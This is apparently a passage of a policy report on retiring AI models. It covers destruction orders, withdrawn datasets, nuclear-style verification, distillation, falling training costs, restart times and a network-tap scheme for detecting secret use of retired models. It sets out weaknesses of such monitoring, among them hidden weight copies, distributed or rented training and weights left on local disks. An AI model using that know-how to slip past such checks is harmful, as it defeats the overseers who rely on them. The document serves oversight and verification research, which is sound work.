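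This makes unlearning harder to verify than destruction in one respect. Finding the file shows that a destruction order has failed, but someone checking unlearning already has the file and still can't be sure what is in it.

### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

Destruction orders are addressed to particular companies. A dataset that has been public may have thousands of holders, and its publisher usually just takes down the download page and asks people to stop using the data.

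*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of images of people. Microsoft and Duke University had withdrawn two of these, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, in 2019 after criticism over privacy and surveillance, but researchers kept using both. Copies were still available, and other people had made new datasets from them, often under different names. Models trained on the images were also in circulation, so a developer could benefit from a withdrawn dataset without downloading it.

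Later work suggests that this was a general problem. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) found several more datasets that had continued to circulate after withdrawal, and no standard procedure for withdrawing one. They proposed that publishers explain why they are withdrawing a dataset, set a timeline and allow appeals. They also proposed that journals and conferences check submitted papers for withdrawn datasets, and that a central repository list them. This list would help a verifier check an inventory of training data, since it would link a dataset's different names and versions.

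In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images, included links to child sexual abuse material. LAION, the German non-profit that had published the list, took it down and released a cleaned version in August 2024, but could not delete images that other people had already downloaded. The Stanford report also recommended that distributors stop offering models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on LAION data, without added safeguards. It recommended this only "where feasible" because many people already had the weights.

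### Do destruction orders deter?

The best argument for destroying models is that lesser penalties can leave a company better off for having broken the law. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum order an "important course correction", as the JOLT Digest reported. He contrasted it with earlier cases in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but both kept the technology they had built with the data. The argument is stronger when the regulator can't impose a fine, because losing the model may then be the only serious consequence a company faces. For example, Reuters reported that the FTC had no authority to issue penalties for the violations it alleged against OkCupid.

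Whether the threat deters anyone depends on timing as well as on the chance of being caught. If a company gains G by using data without permission, and would lose a model worth L with probability p, the order is a deterrent only if

p × L > G

Suppose that skipping consent saves a company $2 million and its model is worth $10 million. The chance of a deletion order then has to exceed 20 percent to deter the company. If the model's value has fallen to $1 million by the time a long investigation ends, even a certain order isn't enough. Clarifai deleted its models twelve years after it received the photos, when any it had trained in 2014 were probably worth very little.

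Critics object that the remedy can be out of proportion to the offence. "In whole or in part" sets no minimum, so an order with that wording would cover a model trained on 10 billion images even if only 3 million of them, or 0.03 percent, were unlawful. Everalbum's models depended heavily on its users' photos, and few people outside the company needed those models. Destroying a general-purpose model would hurt millions of innocent customers, so a regulator might hesitate to order it. A large developer that expected this hesitation would have little reason to fear the remedy. Meador's condition that a remedy has to "actually solve the problem" allows for destroying a model that exists only because of unlawful data, but makes it hard to justify destroying one that would be nearly the same without that data.

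Destruction orders can be useful even though nobody can prove that no copy exists anywhere. A sworn statement that the material was destroyed exposes a named person to prosecution if it is false, and a company that secretly kept a model would find it hard to sell without employees or customers noticing. These deterrents are weakest against a company that uses the model only internally or is outside the regulator's reach.

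Regulators could also make cheating easier to detect by collecting a hash of the model and a set of reference answers before the company deletes the model. None of the American orders described here appears to require either.

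## Why a retired model is not a fixed stockpile

Anyone with access to a trained model's weights can copy them, so there may be copies that no inventory lists. Someone who has never had a copy can also train another model with the same abilities, so even a complete inventory doesn't show that the abilities are gone. Regulators who order a company to destroy a model nevertheless treat it the way inspectors treat plutonium, as a stock that is gone once it is removed from certain places.

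### Why inspectors can count nuclear material

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how states check nuclear treaties and how much would carry over to AI. Inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in a form that can explode is the hardest step in making a bomb, while designing and assembling it is relatively simple. Both materials are fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. If inspectors can account for all the uranium and plutonium in a country, they know none of it has gone into weapons.

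Secret production of nuclear material also leaves evidence. Centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A disk that once held a model looks like any other disk after its owner has properly overwritten it.

Nuclear inspectors failed to notice that Iraq was close to building a weapon in buildings next to ones they visited, and other countries discovered this only after defeating Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites, and Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system. Inspectors still can't strictly prove that a country has no hidden programme. They rely on the fact that such a programme needs buildings, equipment, material and staff for years, and that one of these will probably give it away. Inspectors looking for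 copies of a model couldn't rely on this, because one person can hide a copy on a disk.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison altogether in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can get only from them. In their view, AI has no such input. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them in large numbers, and the few companies that dominate the supply chain will not do so forever.

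Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even the oldest nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas the value of an AI model depends on how well it performs. A state that secretly keeps a retired model therefore gains less from it each year as its rivals' models improve, so it has less reason to cheat. But a better model elsewhere doesn't reduce the risk that the old one could help someone make a biological weapon.

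| | Plutonium | Model weights | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an owner gets more | Runs a reactor and a reprocessing plant | Copies a file | Buys from a few manufacturers |
| What gives hidden stock away | Radiation, stray particles | Nothing, unless someone runs the model or talks | Purchase records, power use at large sites |
| Whether someone can do without it | Only with enriched uranium | Yes, by training another model | Partly, with more efficient methods |

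### Why deletion is hard to prove to a rival

The most developed argument that nobody can verify the deletion of a model comes from Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours international limits on AI development, and his subject is "catastrophically dangerous" models. By this he means models that could cause a catastrophe directly, help substantially to build one that could, or do either after modification. His argument runs roughly as follows:

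1. Weights are files, and files are easy to copy. Those of the top open models come to about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.
2. Ordinary training already creates many copies. The developer runs many instances of the model on different chips and saves numerous checkpoints along the way.
3. Records of the training can't rule out further copies. Even if the logs were tamper-proof, the developer might extract the weights from the hardware, and would find this much easier than an outsider would.
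4. A copy may have left the site before anyone began watching.
5. A state that has deleted every copy therefore may have no way to show other states that it has.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) puts the files of Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 1.56 terabytes. An ordinary one-gigabit office connection could send them in about three and a half hours.

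The second premise is true but supports the argument less than it seems to. Most copies made during training are in the same few buildings, and inspectors with access to the cluster could deal with them there, for example by requiring a proof of secure erasure. Copies that have left those buildings are harder to deal with. An agreement that placed inspectors in the data centre before training began would weaken the fourth premise considerably, but no international body inspects AI training today, so that premise applies to every model that now exists. Thieves may also have taken weights without the developer noticing, in which case even an honest declaration would be incomplete.

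The third premise deserves the most attention because engineers might be able to weaken it. If they could build hardware that resisted tampering by its own operator, a log of every copy would be useful evidence. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, but this describes present methods and doesn't rule out future ones.

Deletion is still useful if the argument is right, because a state that honestly deletes a dangerous model reduces the danger even when its rivals can't confirm it. Verifiers also have sources other than hardware. Baker notes that whistleblowers, spies and careless accomplices have helped to expose breaches of nuclear treaties. An engineer told to hide a copy of a model might also talk. However, fewer people need to know about a hidden disk than about an enrichment plant, so verifiers would have fewer potential informants.

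Few retirements need this level of proof. Barnett's argument applies where a hidden copy would be very valuable and no authority could punish someone for lying about having one. He concludes that states would then have to monitor the computers that could run the model, and that never training it would be far cheaper. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone with a few chips can run it.

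### Published and leaked weights

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of the risks of general-purpose AI, lists developers' inability to decommission downloadable or leaked models as a distinct hazard. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a similar warning about systems others have built on released or leaked weights.

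Everyone who downloads the weights has a complete working model that doesn't need to contact the developer, so the developer can't turn it off. As *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains, users can modify the model, run it on their own machines and pass it on without the developer knowing.

Some developers make users accept terms before downloading a model's weights. This produces a list of the first recipients, which would help with an inventory, but the list doesn't include anyone those recipients gave copies to. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading further if a developer shares them with only a small group, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

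Developers therefore have to do most of their safety work before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sorts models into risk zones and tells developers to suspend a release if the model crosses a red line. If they find out after release that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework calls for "ecosystem-level responses" because they can't reverse the release. That might mean asking hosting sites to remove the files, asking cloud companies not to run them, or protecting whatever the model threatens. The only safeguard that stays with the weights is the model's safety training, which users may be able to undo with further training.

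Anyone who wants to use a model's weights also needs the hardware to run them. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware, and more for heavy use, so few of the people who download it can run it on their own hardware. But they can rent the chips, and smaller models need much less. Inkling-Small, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines, fits on a single data-centre chip.

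### Distillation

Someone without a copy of a model can try to reproduce its abilities through distillation. They send the existing model, called the teacher, many prompts and train a new model, the student, to give similar answers. Someone who has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, which contain more information than the answers alone.

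The savings from distillation can be large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which was distilled from Google's language model BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with 40 percent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 percent of the computing power used for BERT. That 3 percent doesn't include training BERT itself, so distillation saves computing power only for developers who can use a model that has already been trained.

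Retiring a model gives it only limited protection from distillation. After the shutdown, outsiders can't send it new prompts, but they can still train on the answers they have already collected. Customers' logs may contain millions of these answers. Outsiders can also distill the model's successors, which are usually better teachers and are still commercially available.

Distillation is also hard to confirm, since comparing weights doesn't reveal it. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which early testers placed close to the best American models. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* (2026) reported that Western companies often accuse Chinese ones of catching up through distillation. But Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that Kimi K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". In *On Kimi K3*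 (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered distillation from Claude "clearly part of the story" but nowhere near all of it.

These two views are compatible, but a verifier could not use either to determine what share of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude. A treaty or court order that covered models distilled from a retired one would need a rule for such cases. Without a planted fingerprint or Moonshot's own training records, a verifier would mostly be comparing the style of the models' answers.

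### The falling cost of training

Developers can also reproduce an old model's abilities without using it at all, because training methods improve. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually measure it as the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If that need falls by the same factor every year, the cost of matching an old model is

C(t) = C0 / g^t

where C0 is the cost of the original training run, t is the number of years since then and g is the yearly factor. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. For a run that cost $100 million, the cost after two years would be

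$100 million / 3² = about $11 million

at the low end, and

$100 million / 60² = about $28,000

at the high end. A mid-sized company could afford the first and a hobbyist the second. The table adds two estimates from between these extremes.

| Yearly factor (g) | Where it comes from | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
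| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 16 | Scher's median | $6.3 million | $390,000 | $24,000 |
| 60 | Scher's weighted average | $1.7 million | $28,000 | $460 |

The last column shows the formula's limits. Nobody will reproduce a $100 million model for $460, and a fourth year at the same rate would lower the cost to $8. The higher rates describe what happened over a year or two and can't continue for long from the same starting point.

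### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

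The estimates of 16 and 60 come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Aaron Scher, who like Barnett works at MIRI, used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly developers catch up with a level of ability that someone else has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading because the follower knows that the goal is possible and can use the earlier model to produce training data. The speed of catching up is the right measure for a retired model because someone has already built it.

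For each of several scores on a benchmark index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less computing power than any before them, and fitted a line to show how fast the computing power needed fell. Most of these lines rest on fewer than ten models, and the yearly reduction ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000, with a median of 16. The figure of 60 is an average of the lines, using weights that Scher chose. His overall estimate is 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

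One commenter objected that the results depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, because almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57 (which he had rounded to 60) to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter accepted that the objection was wrong. But it does point to a weakness in the method: differences in how much computing power developers used can look like improvements in training methods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score band as Grok 3 about a week later with far less computing power, and training methods had not improved that much in a week.

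*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) contains a similar calculation, with results from 2 to 400 and a median of about 10. The paper describes the method as "quite unreliable". Benchmarks are another source of error because developers may train newer models to do well on the tests used for the comparison.

Some of the measured progress may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with about 10^15 arithmetic operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much training. The study extrapolates from small experiments like these and attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as runs get bigger. If that is right, someone trying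 to reproduce a model on a small budget would benefit less from better methods than the averages suggest.

Epoch AI reviewed this evidence, and its best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. That seems reasonable for planning, as long as nobody relies on it too heavily. At that rate, matching a $100 million model would cost $1 million after two years.

### What the formula leaves out

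The formula covers only the computing power for one successful run. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.3 times a year, which would reduce the low-end figure from $11 million to $6.6 million.

The formula also leaves out failed experiments, salaries and data, so reproduction costs more than the formula's estimate. Data may be the largest of these omissions, because Epoch AI suspects that better data explains most of the measured progress and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. A newcomer would have to buy similar data or generate it with another developer's model. If it uses another developer's model, its training cost doesn't include what that developer spent.

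A model that costs less to train can also cost more to run, because many recent models reach a given score by working through a problem at length before answering instead of through more training.

When two models are said to have "the same ability", this usually means they have the same benchmark score. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o's return would not have been satisfied with an equally capable model, but a treaty partner worried about what a model can do would be right to treat the two as equivalent.

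Scher's comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba shows how quickly the training computation needed to match an older model can fall. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024. About seven and a half months later it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did better on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training computation. At that rate, the computation needed would fall about 40-fold in a year. The newer model used many more words to reach its answers, however, so it cost more to run on the same tests. Alibaba also had the older model and the data and staff behind it, so an outsider would probably have needed longer.

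### How soon others catch up

Developers keep publishing weights, so anyone can check whether rivals match leading models without relying on the formula. The engineer Sebastian Raschka has compared open and closed models released since May 2024. For each open model, he finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counts the days between them. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), a Japanese summary of his analysis, reports that the best open model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached its score 93 days earlier. Most of the open models were two to six months behind at release.

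Other measurements give a similar or somewhat longer delay.

| Source | Delay of open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | 3 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

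The first figure comes from Epoch AI's data on open and closed models. Tom's Hardware reported Mozilla's figure, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* (2026) reported the UK institute's, which had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The last two rows explain some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compared tests with public questions to tests with secret ones, and open models did relatively worse on the secret tests. Their developers may have trained them on material close to the public questions, so the gap on real work is probably longer than three months.

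Even ten months is less time than companies usually keep a model on sale. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and plans to remove it from the API on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. By then, on any of these measures, people will have been able to download models of about the same ability for at least half a year. Even if OpenAI destroyed every copy of GPT-5 that day and proved it had done so, nearly all of the model's capabilities would still be available in other models.

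The same may not be true of a specialised model trained on data that nobody else has, such as a company's internal records or classified material. Few people would be trying to reproduce it, and general benchmarks don't measure how close they are. Controlling the copies and the data could therefore still control who has the ability.

### What can still be counted

Supporters of AI treaties reply that although weights may be impossible to count, training a leading model still takes large clusters, advanced chips and skilled staff, which inspectors can count. Baker is cautiously optimistic for this reason. The supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than the one for uranium, and by Baker's rough estimate, inspecting large data centres would cost no more than nuclear inspections. But it would require chips that can show what they have been used for without exposing their owners'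 secrets, and states would have to start with a limited system and extend it. Barnett also recommends tracking existing chips and keeping their manufacture in a few places.

For the newest models this is a good answer. If training one takes 100,000 chips, nobody can do it in a basement. The question is how long the same ability stays that expensive. If the chips needed fall by a factor of g each year, the time until a run that once took N0 chips takes only N is

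t = ln(N0 / N) / ln(g)

Suppose inspectors can find any cluster of more than 100 chips. The table shows how long a model would stay out of reach of smaller clusters, assuming the same type of chip and the same training time.

| Chips for the original run | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 100,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

These periods begin when the developer first trains the model, so a year or more has often passed by the time the model is retired. At Epoch AI's rate, a model trained on 100,000 chips and retired after sixteen months would be protected for less than two more years. A model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2023 would need ten today at that rate, or about 370 at the slowest rate. Inspectors would miss a training run on ten chips but could still find one on 370. Even at the slowest rate, though, the number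 needed would drop below their detection limit of 100 chips in a little over a year.

Inspectors who watched only the biggest training runs would miss reproductions sooner still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power behind the largest runs grows about fivefold each year. After two years, the largest run would use 25 times as much computing power as the original. Even at g = 3, matching the original would by then take a ninth of its computing power, or 1/225 of what the largest run uses. A treaty would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold, which would mean monitoring more and more sites, many of them doing harmless work.

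Several developments could shorten these periods. Researchers are working on ways to spread a training run over many small clusters, each of which might escape inspection. Developers can also rent chips abroad, so a count of the chips in a country doesn't show how much computing power its companies use. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, said Chinese companies do this easily, according to The Decoder. The cloud provider's records would show the rental if the provider's government were willing to share them.

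States could try to lengthen the periods by slowing progress. Barnett thinks any restraint that has to last more than a few months would need some limits on research, and suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. Only a small number of people can advance the state of the art, and a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might attract notice. But reproducing a retired model takes less talent than inventing it did, because much of the method has usually become public by then. Moonshot AI had roughly 300 employees when it released Kimi K3. Barnett also expects developers to try to get AI systems to do the research themselves, and if they succeed, the number of human experts will matter less.

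Counting these inputs is therefore most useful for perhaps two or three years after training, and for a model near the front of the field whose weights have never been public. It can't detect someone who kept a copy, because that person doesn't need to train anything and needs only enough chips to run the model.

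## Checking whether a retired system could still run

A hidden copy of a retired model does nothing until someone loads it onto a computer. A verifier who can't be sure of finding every copy can instead check whether anyone could run the system again, with what components and how soon. Nuclear inspectors follow detailed rules for this kind of check when a plant closes.

### How a nuclear plant leaves inspection

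A country's duties to the IAEA continue after it switches a reactor off. More than 200 nuclear facilities had permanently stopped operating by March 2023, according to Wagman, in *Applying Nuclear Safeguards During Decommissioning*. Before the IAEA ends routine inspections at such a site, it has to confirm that the operator has moved all the nuclear material to a known location, and that it has removed the essential equipment or made it inoperable. For a reactor, the process runs in this order:

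1. The operator moves the spent fuel to a storage or disposal site. Inspectors typically install extra cameras or detectors and watch the transfer, so that they know where the fuel is at all times.
2. The operator dismantles the essential equipment. The reactor core is the most important piece and goes last.
3. The country sends the IAEA its final design information, which describes the plant as it now is.
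4. Inspectors verify that no nuclear material remains and that the essential equipment is gone or no longer works.
5. The IAEA stops its routine inspections and design checks.

The IAEA encourages countries to update a plant's design information throughout decommissioning, and it revises its checks as the plant changes. *Knowledge Transfer and Training in Safeguards for Decommissioned Nuclear Facilities*, a US project report for 2022, notes that inspection takes less effort as material and equipment leave the site.

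The IAEA's glossary has a separate term for each stage of closure.

| Status | Operations | Nuclear material | Essential equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut-down | Stopped, perhaps only for maintenance | Still there | The plant could restart in a short time |
| Closed-down | Permanently stopped | Removed | The IAEA has not yet confirmed that it is gone or inoperable |
| Decommissioned for safeguards purposes | Permanently stopped | Removed | Removed or inoperable |

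By these definitions, most retired AI models are only shut down. The operator has stopped running the model, but the weights are in storage and the chips are nearby. If the operator moved the weights to a monitored archive elsewhere, the system would be closed down. It would be decommissioned only if the site also could not run the model after the weights were returned.

### When inspectors cannot reach the equipment

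Inspectors normally confirm that equipment is inoperable by looking at it in person. They could no longer do this at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station after an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors on 11 March 2011. The three cores largely melted within three days, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima Daiichi*.

*Responding to Evolving Safeguards Challenges at Fukushima Dai-ichi* (Murray, Persin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the IAEA lost track of the site's 14,633 fuel assemblies, or bundles of fuel rods, because its cameras had no power and its inspectors couldn't reach the seals on the reactors. The IAEA followed its procedure for such cases and opened an "anomaly" for each facility, a formal record that it could not draw a conclusion about the material there. An anomaly stays open until inspectors have verified the material again.

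About 70 percent of the assemblies were in buildings that inspectors could enter again in October 2011, and the inspectors had verified all of these assemblies within four years of the accident. Another 20 percent were in cooling pools at the damaged reactors, and inspectors have been checking those as the operator, TEPCO, removes them. The remaining 10 percent or so had been in the reactor cores that melted. By August 2021, the IAEA had verified more than 80 percent of the total.

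For the rest, the IAEA looks for signs that anyone is taking material away. It put cameras and purpose-built radiation detectors on a hillside facing the damaged reactors, where they can detect someone lifting an unshielded fuel assembly out of a pool. It adds cameras whenever TEPCO builds a new route that fuel could leave by. Inspectors visit agreed locations at short notice. The usual rules for short-notice visits don't allow routine visits to the same places, so Japan invited the inspectors under a different provision. TEPCO also shares radiation surveys and video from its robots.

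These measures have produced different results for different reactors. Unit 4's core was empty when the earthquake struck, and TEPCO had removed all the fuel from its pool by the end of 2014. The IAEA closed the anomaly for Unit 4 and now visits to confirm that the unit is still closed down. TEPCO finished removing the fuel from Unit 3's pool in February 2021, but that unit's anomaly remains open because nobody has recovered the melted core.

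The IAEA must also eventually decide whether the wrecked reactors could run again, although radiation keeps inspectors away from much of the essential equipment. *Determination of 'Decommissioned for Safeguards Purposes' of the Post-Accident Facilities* (Murray, Horton and colleagues, 2023) suggests assessing all the systems a reactor needs to operate, instead of inspecting every item. For example, a reactor can't run without cooling, so inspectors who knew that the cooling system was beyond repair might not need to see the control equipment.

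Inspectors could do all this only because Japan cooperated. The IAEA has had no access to North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site since April 2009. Although it still had satellite images, the agency said in a September 2022 report, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, that it could not confirm whether the facilities were operating.

### After the chemical stockpiles

Chemical weapons inspectors have already had to decide what to do once all the declared weapons are gone. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States, the last member with declared weapons (OPCW, 2024), finished destroying them in July 2023. By then, members had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the OPCW's supervision, according to *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW*, by the organisation's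 director-general (Arias, 2024).

That total covers only what members declared. Jakob notes in *Chemical weapon control and disarmament* that the convention had 193 members at the end of 2023, and that Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not members. Membership does not guarantee compliance either, since Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

The OPCW increased its visits to the chemical industry in the same year, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Members must declare permitted work with chemicals that could pose a risk, and some of these declarations lead to inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. The OPCW's rules set out separate regimes for three lists of chemicals and for other chemical plants. They also allow one member to request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another.

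An ordinary chemical factory has legitimate uses, so inspectors can't ask its owner to dismantle it just because someone could misuse it. Instead, they ask for declarations and make visits, with no planned end date. AI chips are more like these factories than like a reactor, because their owners will want to keep using them after retiring a particular model.

### A model's essential components

Nuclear operators in the EU give regulators a list of the essential equipment at each installation. The table below is a tentative version of such a list for an AI model. It is extrapolated from the nuclear rules and is not a published standard, and its times are rough estimates.

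| Component | How a verifier could check its removal | How fast the operator could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Watch the operator wipe or destroy every declared disk | Minutes to hours from a hidden copy, weeks to months by retraining |
| Decryption keys | Watch the operator destroy the devices that hold them | Seconds from a backup, otherwise probably never |
| Serving code (the software that loads the weights and handles requests) | Search the operator's code archives | Minutes from a backup, days or weeks to rewrite |
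| Sufficient chips | Count them and confirm that they are off or gone | Minutes to switch on, hours or days to rent, months to buy |
| Training data | Wipe or destroy disks, as for the weights, but across more storage | Hours or days from a copy, months to collect again |
| Training recipe | Collect documents and interview staff | At once if written down, months if staff have to work it out again |

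Chips are the only component an inspector can count with confidence, but they are also among the quickest to replace, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspectors have the least control over the training recipe, because they cannot erase it from an engineer's memory.

Removing a component delays a restart only if the operator can't restore it quickly. If the operator can work on all the missing components at the same time, the restoration time is

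T = max(t1, t2, …, tn) + s

where t1 to tn are the times needed to restore each missing component, and s is the time needed to load and test the system afterwards. The slowest component determines the delay. An operator who removed the chips, the code and one copy of the weights, all of which it could replace within a day, would have gained the verifier about a day. Destroying a key with no backup would do far more, provided that no unencrypted copy of the weights existed.

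The IAEA also considers time when it classifies nuclear material. It puts fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium in a different category from the plutonium in spent fuel, because turning them into weapon parts would take less time and effort.

### How long a restart would take

Suppose a company has archived a model with 1 terabyte of encrypted weights, along with its serving code, and has enough chips free. A manager needs an hour to approve the restart and release the key. Meanwhile, an engineer copies the weights to the servers over a 10-gigabit link:

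8,000 gigabits / 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Getting the key takes longer than the copying, so the components are ready after an hour. If loading the model takes another 30 minutes and testing it takes an hour, the model is running again after two and a half hours. Renting chips might add a day. If nobody kept the serving code, rewriting it could add a week or more.

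Real cases are hard to find. GPT-4o's quick return to ChatGPT isn't one, because the model had been running in the API all along.

Now suppose that the company has destroyed every copy of the weights but still has the data and the recipe. The original training run used 10,000 chips for 100 days, or a million chip-days. Allow 30 days to prepare the run and another 30 for final training and testing. The time needed is

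T = 60 + 1,000,000 / (N × g)

where N is the number of chips and g is the improvement in training efficiency since the original run. The table gives the result in days for a company that starts again one year later, using no improvement and two of the yearly rates discussed earlier.

| Chips available | g = 1 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 160 | 93 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 1,060 | 393 | 160 |

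Retraining with the original recipe would normally produce slightly different weights, and retraining with a more efficient recipe would produce a different model of about the same ability. A court could not rely on either retrained model to examine the old model's behaviour.

These times affect how often an inspector needs to visit. If an archived model can be running again in two and a half hours, a monthly visit proves very little, because the operator could run the model for weeks and stop it the night before. Retraining gives inspectors more time to notice, but less than the totals in the table, because in the fastest case the company uses the 10,000 chips at full scale for only ten of the 70 days. An inspector who came once a month could miss the training run unless it showed up in the site's records.

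### Approved models and network taps

When a restart takes only hours, a verifier has to monitor the computers continuously. It can't easily search all their activity for one retired model, because the operator might have renamed or compressed it. Instead, the parties can agree on a list of approved models, remove each model when it is retired, and require the operator to show that every computation used a model on the list.

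Cankaya's design for monitoring data centres in rival states works this way. Developers would give an independent body a hash of every model and checkpoint, without revealing the weights, and would need approval before using a model even inside the company. The evidence comes from network taps, devices that read the traffic on a cable. The operator's servers must have no other connection to the outside world. The taps collect evidence all the time:

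1. A request reaches the servers through a tapped cable, and the model's reply leaves the same way.
2. The tap computes hashes of all the traffic. It doesn't interpret the contents or know where one request ends and the next begins.
3. Only the hashes go to the verifier. A splitter sends an identical copy to the operator, who recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap has not leaked anything else.
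4. The operator keeps the original traffic, or a way of reproducing it, and a list of which hashes belong to which requests.

The verifier can check this evidence at any later date:

1. It picks some of the hashes at random.
2. The operator sends the matching traffic to an isolated group of computers at its own site, with the details needed to repeat the computation.
3. Each side has its own computer there. Both check that the traffic matches the hashes, reconstruct the request and run it again on the model that the operator says it used.
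4. Both computers check whether that model is on the approved list and whether the use was allowed.
5. The two computers compare their conclusions. If they agree that nothing is wrong, the verifier learns only that those hashes passed.

Suppose the operator secretly uses a retired model to answer some requests. When the verifier picks one of them to check, it already holds a hash of the reply, so if the operator supplies different traffic, the hash won't match. If the operator supplies the real reply but claims an approved model produced it, that model will probably give a different answer when the computers rerun the request.

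The verifier doesn't have to check everything. If a retired model produces a fraction f of the replies and the verifier tests r of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^r

Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. At a million tests a day, a retired model that answered one request in a million would have a 63 percent chance of being caught on the first day and a 99.9 percent chance within a week, assuming that a rerun always exposes the wrong model.

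That assumption is weakest for short replies, because an old model and its successor may both answer "yes" to the same question. Cankaya suggests also recording hashes of the model's intermediate calculations, which would differ even when the answers matched. The same model can also give slightly different results on different chips, because the chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Controlling the order of the calculations can make the results identical, but this would have to work across a whole data centre.

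The taps also can't detect data that was already on the servers when the taps were installed. An operator could have left the retired weights on a local disk, so the verifier would first need to wipe the servers' memory and disks. After that, anyone bringing the weights back would have to send them through a tapped cable or carry a drive past the guards.

### Why the design doesn't rely on trusted chips

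Neither government would trust a complicated chip that the other had made. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In this design, both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. For everything else, each side uses its own computer and compares the results.

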